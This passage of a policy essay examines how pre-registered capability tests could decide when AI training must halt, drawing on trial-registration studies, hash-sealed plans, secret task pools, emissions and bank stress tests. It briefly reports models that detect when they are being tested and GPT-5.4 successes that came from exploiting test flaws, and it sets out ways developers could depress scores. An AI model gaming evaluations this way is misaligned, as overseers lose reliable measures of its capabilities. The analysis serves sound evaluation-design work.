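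Economics gives a cleaner comparison, because registered studies with and without an analysis plan appeared in the same journals in the same years. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised experiments, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the articles, 83 counted as pre-registered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one passes the conventional test of statistical significance. This produces too many results that just pass and too few that just miss.

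Registration alone made no visible difference, but studies with an analysis plan showed less p-hacking, at least around the 5% significance level that economists care about most. This suggests that the detail in the plan is the useful part.

The plans may not have caused the difference, though. Researchers chose whether to attach one, and careful researchers may be more willing to. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern might not last if journals or funders made plans compulsory, as a halt rule would. They also counted a study as pre-registered if it was registered before the trial ended, so some plans may have been filed after part of the data was collected. They call their own study exploratory because they can't prove they posted its plan before running any analysis.

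Their method could still be useful to a regulator. If testers were lowering scores slightly to keep training going, certified results would cluster at 47%, 48% and 49% and thin out just above the threshold. A regulator would need many tests to detect that pattern, and would detect it late.

### Do people follow their plans?

In autumn 2015, a team at Oxford set out to check every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team compared each trial with its protocol or, if no protocol was public, its registry entry. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that allows authors to change their outcomes if they declare the change.

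Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes that they had specified beforehand. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Since a declared change counted as correct, the figures measure how often authors failed to declare changes, not whether the changes favoured the treatment. On that question, Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked for an effect and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

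The team then wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The New England Journal of Medicine* explained that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. That is a long time for an unpaid reader, but a regulator deciding whether to stop a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars could easily spare it.

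Psychologists did no better in the early years. Claesen and colleagues examined the 23 articles that carried a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans among them. The researchers excluded four plans because they couldn't tell which document was final, and seven because basic details such as the statistical analysis or the sample size were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan throughout, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 departed from the plan in at least one respect without fully disclosing it.

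The undisclosed changes most often concerned the analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12), and a threshold test is sensitive to both. Psychologists mostly gave mundane reasons, such as a reviewer's request for something different, a typing error in the plan, or a detail that seemed too trivial to report. One team disclosed that it had recruited 81 children instead of 80. Claesen and colleagues don't treat the deviations as evidence of misconduct, and they point out that their sample is small and dates from when pre-registration was new. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* used the same checking tool on a different group and found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

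These researchers had little to lose from being caught, and little to gain from a particular deviation beyond a tidier paper. A tester under a halt rule would have more to lose and more to gain. That could make the tester more or less likely to follow the protocol, depending mainly on whether anyone compares the report with the plan.

### Registered plans in AI testing

AI evaluators have begun to adopt pre-registration, though so far mostly as proposals. The fullest is *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, meant especially for small and medium-sized teams. They write that commercial developers have a strong incentive to report the benchmarks, comparisons and metrics that make their systems look good. Under the protocol, the evaluator fixes the goals, designs the test and writes the project plan, then submits all of it to a time-stamped repository. The plan can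 still change after it is pre-registered.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, the summary on the project's website, describes a research tool, as the order of its steps confirms. Evaluators register first, then run pilot tests and adjust the protocol if they find problems. Later they take a first look at the data and may adjust the analysis plan to fit any unexpected patterns. They explain every deviation in the final report. This is honest and sensible when a reader will weigh the evidence. But when the result automatically decides whether training stops, the first look at the data shows the tester which adjustment would keep training going. A halt test could therefore copy most of PREP-Eval but would have to drop that step.

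Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have even more freedom. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for a standardised process in which auditors can still choose specific methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. The auditor it describes is an expert who gives an opinion on a whole company. Such an expert needs room to follow leads, and would be a poor fit for a rule that depends on one number.

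*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a checklist for grading how companies publicly report their chemical and biological benchmark tests. One criterion is whether the report states which results would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous capability. Another is whether the report gives the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong and states whether the company pre-registered them. As worded, a report that says the company did not pre-register them would satisfy the pre-registration part. McCaslin and colleagues also state that the checklist grades the reporting and not the test, so a company could score well by fully describing a weak evaluation.

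Nobody seems to have counted how many AI evaluators register their plans. The closest evidence is a survey of public results in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which covers 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. The median benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the items in their scheme, and 96.5% of the reported scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Their framework has a place for pre-registration, but they included in the cards only what usually leaves a published trace, and left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. These figures therefore don't measure how many tests had a registered plan, but they do show that outsiders could check little in most cases, whether or not a plan was registered.

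In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and is one of the few to have tried it at scale. Gringras studied whether the software wrapped around a model changes how safely the model appears to behave, testing six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in each of three kinds of wrapper, and scoring 60,112 responses. Gringras posted the plan and the main analysis to a public repository beforehand.

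Gringras's plan lists 29 choices that could affect the results, and it is the best available measure of how much a careful tester has to write down. Gringras then reran the analysis with different settings to check how much some of these choices mattered. The main check varied three choices, which gave 18 combinations, and a broader exploratory check varied nine, which gave 384. Most of the 29 therefore stayed at a single setting in both checks. Listing a choice in a plan fixes it but doesn't show whether a different choice would have changed the results.

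One of the choices was how to recognise a refusal, and Gringras used an AI model as the judge. A simpler program that searches for typical refusal phrases would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. Switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended answers, each with its own scoring method, also changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. These benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness and similar behaviour, and some capability tests are easier to score, such as whether a model finds a hidden file in a simulated network. But in many dangerous-capability tests, graders must decide whether a written answer is good enough. If the plan for such a test doesn't name the grader and the grading instructions, much of the verdict will depend on choices the plan didn't fix.

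The study also includes a clearly reasonable deviation from the registered plan. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and later realised that the questions didn't test a safety property at all. Gringras filed an addendum with a proper sycophancy benchmark, kept the old questions as a comparison and explained all this in the paper.

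### Registering before the model exists

Pre-registration normally relies on the data not existing yet. It fails to protect against this problem with a released AI model, because a researcher can privately run the model many times before registering the plan. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the whole experiment and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards.

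Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labels 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as human or machine-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a substantial share of "machine" labels must be wrong. In the other, a model compares people's food diaries for two consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran eleven set-ups, with different prompts and settings, on a series of models, and counted a set-up as rigged if it produced 3% or more "machine" labels or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. When they tried the rigged set-ups on the next model to appear, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second.

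On 25 March 2026 they filed a plan to do the same with future models. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Six of the seven set-ups that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The result is weaker than it looks because the cut-offs are so close to the true values. On 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A set-up that passed by luck would therefore fail on the next model 69% of the time, and the observed failure rate was 73%. Six of the seven set-ups in the forward-looking test came from the diary task. The seventh, from the review task, went from four mislabelled reviews in 100 to two. Thomas and colleagues chose low cut-offs so that small manipulations would show up at this sample size, but this makes it hard to tell whether a manipulation failed to transfer to the next model or had only passed by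 luck. Either finding would be welcome for a halt rule, since a tester who had picked a plan for its lucky score would gain nothing from it.

A regulator could easily apply the idea to training runs, because nobody can tune a test to a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet. But successive checkpoints of one model probably resemble each other far more than Grok resembles a model from another company. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one company's models at a time, the protection fell to as little as 50%, though the numbers were small.

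Fixing the protocol before the test also protects only against fragile tricks, such as a prompt that happens to push one model towards a certain label. A tester could still specify a harness without a network scanner, which lowers every model's score, including those of models that nobody has built yet.

### What a registered plan leaves open

The easiest way for a tester to keep some freedom is to word the plan vaguely. If the plan allows the tester to exclude "attempts affected by technical problems", the tester can decide afterwards what counts as a technical problem without departing from the plan. Claesen and colleagues gave unclear plans the benefit of the doubt, so their count could show fewer deviations for a vague plan than for an exact one. Before accepting a plan, a regulator could test for vagueness by having two analysts apply it to the same invented logs, full of crashes and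 borderline successes, and checking whether they reach the same verdict.

Pilot runs are harder to deal with because testers need them. Nobody can write a good prompt for a network attack without trying it out, so a plan that forbade pilots would guarantee a poor test. Vaccaro instead asks researchers to disclose how many versions of the prompt came before the final one, which models they tried them on and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the reader should know about it. In Vaccaro's simulation of 2,430 reasonable set-ups, AI models showed a well-known human bias, no bias or the reverse bias, depending on the set-up, so a researcher who searched through them could find any of these results.

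Disclosing pilots helps less when the developer runs them to find a weak test. Suppose it tries the two harnesses from the earlier example, with true success rates of 45% and 60%, on last month's checkpoint, using twenty tasks for each. Even with so few tasks, the weaker harness will score lower about four times in five, and the developer can then register that harness properly and report the pilot in full. Readers need each version's score, because a long list of discarded prompts might look like diligence. A halt rule could require the plan's author to file those scores and explain any choice of a lower-scoring version.

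Some tests never reach the registry. Vaccaro notes that running one more configuration of a typical experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. An agent test with long attempts costs more, but a developer can afford it. A registered plan doesn't prevent the developer from running the whole test privately the night before, finding that the model scores 53%, and asking for a postponement or more training before the official run. A fixed schedule of checkpoints makes this harder. The regulator would also need a complete log of every run on the test's networks, held by someone other than the developer. If the developer has its own copy of the networks, the log cannot be complete.

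Some deviations from the plan are plainly right. Suppose the registered test gives 46 successes in 100 attempts, and the tester then discovers that a software bug made the hidden file unreachable on three of the twenty networks. The model could not have succeeded in those 15 attempts, and its score on the other 85 is 54%, which is over the threshold. Keeping to the plan gives the wrong verdict, but correcting the mistake lets the tester decide which networks count after seeing the scores. Next time, or with another developer, the networks that turn out to be faulty might be the ones the model solved.

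The plan can solve part of this problem in advance. It can require a simple script to run the known solution against every network on the morning of the test. Any network where the script fails is dropped before the model makes an attempt, so nobody makes that choice after seeing the scores. A person has to rule on the remaining surprises, and the ruling will be more trustworthy if that person sees the description of the fault but not the scores. The ruling still takes judgement, but the person making it can't know which answer would help the developer unless someone tells them.

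All of this depends on somebody comparing the report with the plan. The medical registries had the backing of laws and guidelines and the public support of journals, but the checking still fell to volunteers, whom the journals mostly turned away. A halt rule could bar the official from signing the certificate until a named checker has accounted for every difference. This check would take a few hours and, unlike COMPare's, would happen before publication.

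In AI testing, public data can replace the plan only in part. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) questions the need for a plan, arguing that public data and materials already let outsiders spot analyses that a researcher ran and left out, or never ran. With the full logs of the network test, anyone could recompute the score with the faulty networks removed or the cheating attempts counted differently. But they would then have several scores and no agreed way to choose among them, and the rule would already have been applied to one. The logs would also have to be complete, and they will often contain working attack methods that no regulator would publish.

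## Publishing the plan without giving away the test

Publishing the plan binds the tester, but it also lets the developer learn which networks its model will have to attack. Schools usually handle the same conflict by publishing the syllabus and marking scheme but not the exam questions. A halt rule can use a similar compromise, although AI developers have more resources than most students and more to gain from getting around it.

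### What each part of a plan gives away

A regulator can decide separately whether to publish a halt test's rules of analysis, its conditions and its tasks. The rules of analysis cover how many attempts count, what happens after a crash and which score triggers the halt. The conditions are the harness, the time and action limits and the checkpoint schedule. The tasks are the simulated networks and their hidden files.

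Publishing the rules of analysis gives away little. The threshold is already in the law, and knowing that a crashed attempt gets one rerun hardly helps anyone raise or lower a score. These are also the rules that testers could most easily bend after seeing the results, so publishing them is most useful.

The case for publishing the test conditions is less clear. Outside experts can't object that the harness lacks a network scanner unless they know it does. But a developer that knows about the 200-action limit could steer its model towards slow, thorough methods that would reach the limit before succeeding.

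The developer learns the most from the tasks, and outsiders lose little by seeing them only after the test. Thomas and colleagues could safely register their datasets, settings and cut-offs openly, because no company would have to stop training over how its model labelled old peer reviews.

Under a halt rule, advance knowledge of the test can distort the score in either direction. Suppose the solutions to four of the twenty tasks in the earlier example appear on a website that ends up in the developer's training data. The model may then solve those four from memory. If its true success rate on the others is 45%, the chance of a halt rises from 41% to 80%, although the model is no better at breaking into networks it hasn't seen. The developer doesn't want this, so it has a reason to keep the tasks out of its training data.

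A developer can also use what it knows to keep the score down, for example by holding back training material that the published tasks call for and adding it after the test. If this makes a model with a true rate of 60% certain to fail four of the twenty tasks, the chance of a halt falls from 87% to 53%. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so familiar conditions may change the result even if the developer does nothing.

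### Car makers and a published test

Until 2017, European regulators measured the fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions of new car models on rollers in a laboratory. The car followed the New European Driving Cycle, a sequence of speeds lasting about twenty minutes, and every manufacturer knew each acceleration in advance. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers and company fleets in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. Cars emitted less than 10% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and around 40% more by the mid-2010s.

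Low official figures became more valuable in those years because the European Union set emission targets for manufacturers and several countries based car taxes on the test result. Much of the manufacturers' response was legal. They could run the test with a fully charged battery and at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, and they adopted technology that saved more fuel in the test than in traffic. Engines that switch off when the car stops did well because the test cycle included a lot of standing still. Some of the gap had other causes, such as air conditioning, which the test left switched off, so the 40% doesn't measure gaming alone.

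Volkswagen went further and committed fraud by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

The European Union later added a road test for some pollutants, in which the car carries a portable analyser through ordinary traffic. The regulations set limits on the trip, such as the share of town and motorway driving, but manufacturers cannot know the exact speeds beforehand. A halt rule could treat test conditions similarly. The plan could state that each attempt allows between 150 and 400 actions, with the exact number drawn at random on the day, so that a model trained to be slightly too slow for 200 actions would sometimes get enough actions to finish.

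Researchers found the gap between cars' tested and actual fuel use because millions of people drive the cars and buy fuel for them. Regulators would lack this advantage with AI. An unfinished AI model has few users, so there may be no comparable records to check a low score against.

### Banks and a secret model

The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year by estimating their losses in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital each bank must hold, so the test has a consequence set in advance, as a capability threshold would.

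*Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that for years the Fed kept much of its stress test method secret, including equations and variables. The argument for secrecy is that a bank with insight into the models could "game the result" to lower its capital requirement, in the words of American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. For example, it could buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, which would improve its result without making it safer.

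*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which banks game a test if the regulator reveals it. If the test is secret, a bank may avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing. The regulator can correct for this by making the secret test easier, but in some circumstances it still does better to disclose part of its method. A secret halt test might make AI developers similarly cautious. A company might avoid teaching its model ordinary network administration because it couldn't tell whether that would trigger a halt.

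The banks pushed for disclosure, and in December 2024 trade groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and others sued the Fed, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. In October 2025, the Fed asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios for the 2026 test (Federal Reserve, 2025). It also proposed publishing each year's draft scenarios by 15 October, taking comments for at least 30 days and publishing the final versions by 15 February (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, 2025).

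In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios substantially similar to the drafts. It also froze the banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that took the comments into account. This meant that test results would not change the requirements while it revised the method. A regulator that did the same under a halt rule would let training continue whatever the score.

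The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* adds that the rule settles the models for the 2027 test, and that from 2028 the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

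Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, warned that the Fed would come to rely on a test that lacked credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, considers the test increasingly hollow. He would stop using it to set capital requirements and keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. Nobody knows yet whether they are right, because the Fed has not run a test under the final rules. Even after it does, gaming may be hard to detect without a serious recession to compare with the forecasts.

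Under the new rule, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two sets of market shocks each year and use the set that causes the larger loss. This makes preparing for a single set less useful. A halt rule could likewise require testing the model in two harnesses and counting the higher score, which would also discourage a developer from arguing for the weaker harness.

### Sealing a plan

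A tester can prove that a plan existed before the test, without showing it to anyone, by publishing a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.

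1. The tester writes the whole plan into a file, including the tasks, the harness and the scoring rules, and adds a long random number.
2. The tester computes the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that the tester can't alter.
3. The evaluator runs the test.
4. The tester reveals the file, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

The random number prevents the developer from guessing the plan. Suppose the only secret is which of two known harnesses the evaluator will use. Without the random number, the developer could write out both versions of the plan, hash them and see which hash matches the published one.

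Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, locked plans in nearly this way, though the tasks didn't need to stay secret for long. The study tests whether three leading AI models can work out the laws of imaginary worlds, such as one in which force produces speed instead of acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and marking scripts into one file, wrote the file's SHA-256 hash in its header and marked that version in git, a system that records every change to a set of files. Whenever anyone submitted a change, a program recomputed the hash and rejected the change if the hashes no longer matched. To fix a flaw, Zhang would have to issue a new version with its own hash and leave the old one in place.

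Checking the files against their recorded hashes would catch a secret edit, but whoever controls the files also controls the program that checks them. An outside timestamp is safer. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a study of an AI agent that edits the internal weights of other models, had its hashes stamped into Bitcoin's public ledger, which no single party can rewrite. The study also sealed the sentence that would report each possible outcome. A halt rule should seal the wording of its certificate in the same way, so that the tester can't choose it after seeing the score.

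A sealed plan is of little use if the evaluator then runs a different test. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents manage a year of experiments, guarded against this with software that would not start unless all 167 locked files matched their recorded hashes. A later audit confirmed that all 21,134 calls went to the planned models with the planned settings.

### What a seal doesn't prove

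A matching hash shows only that the plan hasn't changed. The plan may still be poor, which is why Zhang calls pre-registration "a floor and not a ceiling". Zhang's own results illustrate the problem. Two AI judges, one Claude and one GPT model, marked every answer against the locked criteria, and a human reviewer settled their disagreements. In the world based on Aristotle's physics, the reviewer sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. In the world where force produces speed, the reviewer sided with Claude in 10 of 12. In a third world, 16 of the 18 disputed GPT verdicts were defective, because the judge had either reported forbidden words that weren't in the answer or objected to words that weren't forbidden. If Zhang had sealed a plan with only one judge, the hash would still have matched, but many of the marks would have been wrong.

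A seal also does not control who sees results early. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports an experiment on sixty trained AI systems. The researchers had deposited the protocol with an outside archive and planned to look at no results until all sixty systems were finished. But their software evaluated each system as it was completed, so they knew outcomes before they corrected a figure used in the scoring, from 1,224 to 2,448, and before they issued the verdict. They disclosed all of this and report that the correction left the sixty result records unchanged, but some of the logs that would let an outsider check are missing.

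The most serious gap is that one person can seal several plans. Suppose a tester seals five, each with its own draw of twenty tasks, runs them all and reveals only one. The revealed plan will still match its hash. A model with a true success rate of 60% should be halted, and any single test would miss it 13% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 49%.

Honest researchers also lock more than one plan. For two of the three worlds, Zhang locked a second round with a paragraph added to the prompt asking the model for the smallest possible set of rules. Scores rose, and the main results come from that second round. Zhang discloses this, which is enough for a reader, but a halt rule would need to state beforehand which round counts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, used three numbered "lockboxes" of frozen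 files within three days, plus a dated amendment to the last. Readers can tell from the numbering how many results to expect, provided the researchers numbered everything they sealed.

A regulator can't rely on that, so it needs a register that counts tests when they start. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for checking whether an AI research agent has really discovered something. An independent authority holds the secret test and records each audit before it begins, so a missing audit shows up as a gap. Each audit also uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. For a halt rule, the law might allow a total 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model over its whole training run and divide that among the planned tests. A tester who abandoned an unwelcome test would still have used up its share. Ning and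 colleagues ran their demonstrations themselves and labelled the results as lacking a formal certificate, so nobody has yet shown that the independent authority works in practice.

### The secret pool and its keeper

A developer could still prepare for sealed tasks if someone leaked the file, but a larger pool makes that harder. A custodian, ideally a body separate from the evaluator, might hold 200 simulated networks and use 20 in each test. The custodian numbers the networks and publishes a hash of the whole pool. After the developer hands over the checkpoint, a source of chance that neither side controls, such as the next state lottery draw, determines which 20 networks the evaluator will use. Once the custodian reveals the pool, anyone can repeat the calculation.

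*SlowLab* committed to its random seeds in advance, which prevents anyone from swapping them later. But a tester with a stake in the result could first try many seeds in private, then commit to one that selects hard tasks. A lottery draw held after the custodian has sealed the pool prevents this.

A random draw stops anyone from picking the tasks for a particular model, but it makes the result depend partly on luck. Suppose a model can always solve 90 of the 200 networks and never the other 110, which puts it below a threshold of one half. A draw of 20 will still include at least 10 solvable networks about 40% of the time and cause a false halt. With a draw of 100 and a threshold of 50, this happens about 10% of the time. But larger draws use up the pool faster, and the developer may learn something from every network its model attacks. If the evaluator tests ten checkpoints in one training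 run, with 20 fresh networks each time, it will use all 200.

Secrecy also makes a score harder to check. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairings in their survey had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. With a secret pool, an unconnected laboratory cannot repeat the test and notice a mistake.

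Secure hardware could do some of the custodian's work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system for scoring funding applications in which a protected part of a computer loads the scoring instructions from sealed storage. It hashes the input and output, then signs the record together with an outside timestamp before any data leaves. A halt test built this way could hide the networks from the developer even while the model attacks them, but the hardware would not ensure that the tasks loaded onto it were suitable.

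The people who fill the pool therefore gain the most discretion. A model that can solve 120 of the 200 networks will trigger a halt nearly 90% of the time in a 20-network test. If someone replaces 40 of those 120 with networks that are too hard for it, the chance drops below a quarter. Outsiders cannot see this happen because the pool is secret. The custodian could first try every new network on several older models and publish their success rates, so outsiders would notice if the pool became harder. But the custodian would choose the older models, and a network that is hard for them might be easy for a new one.

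The custodian also decides when to retire a network, whether a fault makes it invalid and how much to reveal afterwards. Some tasks must stay secret permanently, especially in biology, where publishing a realistic test could help someone build a weapon. A developer whose training run was halted would then have no way to check whether the test was fair. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" in the bank tests, and an AI company would have a stronger complaint, since a halt is more drastic than a higher capital requirement. The law could let a vetted expert inspect the tasks on the developer's behalf after the test, but those tasks would then have to leave the pool.

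## Whether a fixed plan can find a model's best performance

A pre-registered plan, whether public or sealed, stops the tester from changing the method after seeing a score. It also stops the tester from improving the method. The strongest argument against fixed plans has three steps:

1. A capability test should find the most a model can do.
2. Testers often discover the best way to bring out an ability only while they are testing.
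3. A tester who must keep to a plan written beforehand may therefore miss an ability that the model has.

A threshold test is meant to find the most a model can do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, asked in early 2025 for evaluations that set reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". The budget matters because nobody can try every method. How close the tester must get to the model's limit depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will misuse the model, the tester only has to do better than criminals could. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible if testers get advantages that the public lacks, such as access to a version without safety training and permission to train it further. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with and must get close to the model's true limit.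 Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done that.

There is also good evidence that testers find the best method late. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British state institute AISI, calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a tester cannot count on last year's best method when registering a plan. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of techniques for uncovering abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, notes that people have often found unsuspected abilities in real models, sometimes long after release.

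*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how hard it is to name the best method beforehand. Starace pre-registered predictions about how three harnesses (also called scaffolds) would perform with five leading models on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks. The simplest harness let the model plan and act in turn, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started. Starace correctly predicted that the choice of harness would matter by at least 10 percentage points. Starace also expected the most capable models to depend least on the harness, but on the harder tasks Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from a structured one. The harness that planned first did not have its predicted advantage on tasks with files, and the three-role harness beat the simplest one on harder tasks only with Anthropic's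 models. A careful researcher with no stake in the result would therefore have registered the wrong harness for some of these models.

### How much the harness changes the score

The largest gap Starace found between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. This difference in tools matters for a study of harness design but not much for a halt test, because the tester chooses the tools too.

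*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software repair tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. A halt threshold of 50% would fall between these scores, just as a threshold of 80% would have fallen between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The budget can matter as much as the harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test on simulated computer networks in which performance improved by up to 59% when the model's budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the highest budget.

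Older estimates of this gap were also large. Starace cites a 2025 study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a coding benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. AISI cites research that equates good elicitation with five to twenty times more training computation. These figures come from earlier models and are weak evidence of the gap today.

Some recent evidence, however, suggests that the choice of harness often has little effect on a model's score. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. No harness led consistently. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *InfoOrgBench*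 (2026), which tests how well models organise scattered information, changing the harness moved the score by at most 2.3 points for seven of nine models.

These studies weaken the argument less than they seem to, because a halt rule applies to one model at a time. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another model. The size of the harness effect also varies with the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement between harnesses' rankings of the same models, and the agreement score ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another.

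Liu and Han also describe a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% when researchers connected it minimally to the benchmark and 73.4% when they connected it fully. A gap that large comes from a poor set-up, which a fixed plan can rule out. Once the set-up is competent, further searching will probably improve scores little for most models and a lot for a few, and nobody can say in advance which models those few will be.

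### A fixed minimum and an open search

A halt rule can address this by dividing the test into two parts. The fixed part follows a registered plan that specifies a minimum effort: a competent harness, the full prompts, a token budget and the number of attempts. Anyone with the logs can check that the tester did all of it. If the model reaches the threshold, training stops. OpenAI already asks for something similar from outsiders who test its models' capabilities. It asks them to run at least a baseline, which it calls a "common floor", through its coding agent, Codex.

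If the fixed part doesn't stop training, an open search follows. The searchers may rewrite the harness, give the model more time or train it further on similar tasks. Training stops if they find a method that brings the model over the threshold; otherwise the earlier result stands. In the running example, the registered run gave 46% and a better harness then gave 60%. The 60% can count in the two-part test, though testers following a strict plan had to ignore it.

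The search can never cancel a halt, because a developer whose model had crossed the threshold could otherwise keep looking for a test that the model failed. In 2024 METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an example protocol for testing whether models could cause harm on their own. METR recommended that developers often respond to a crossed threshold by pausing and building better tests, but warned that they might face intense pressure to build tests that gave the result they wanted.

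Under a one-way rule, some mistaken halts will stand. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, whose time horizon was first estimated at about 13 hours. People who read the logs found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If the threshold had been 10 hours, the first estimate would have caused a halt and the review would have reversed it. The registered plan therefore has to include the check for cheating and its rules, and the check has to happen before anyone announces a verdict. A check made during the later search would come too late to reverse a halt.

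### Limiting the search

An open search without a limit is like reporting the highest of several runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts at the simulated networks, whichever harness the searchers use, and training halts if it succeeds in at least 50 of 100 attempts. A single run has a 2.7% chance of halting training by luck. If the searchers try ten harnesses, the chance that at least one reaches 50 is about 24%. With fifty harnesses it is 75%, so a searcher who wants to stop a company can do so by continuing to try harnesses.

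METR's 2024 protocol partly solves this problem by having testers improve their methods on one set of tasks and then score the model on a separate set. In the network test, the searchers could try hundreds of harnesses on practice networks, where no score counts, then choose one and run it on networks that neither they nor the model had seen. A harness that was just lucky on the practice networks would have no advantage on the new ones.

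The law also has to limit how many of these confirmation tests the searchers may run. Five tests of 20 networks each would use 100 of the 200 networks in the secret pool. The rule can then divide the total allowed risk of a false halt among the tests, as in the register of audits described earlier. If that total is 5%, each of the five tests can have a risk of about 1%, which means raising the bar from 50 successes to 52.

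| Search rule | Successes needed out of 100 | Chance of halting the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50 | 2.7% |
| Ten harnesses, best score counts | 50 | 24% |
| Fifty harnesses, best score counts | 50 | 75% |
| Practice first, then up to five confirmation tests | 50 | 13% |
| Practice first, then up to five confirmation tests | 52 | 4.9% |

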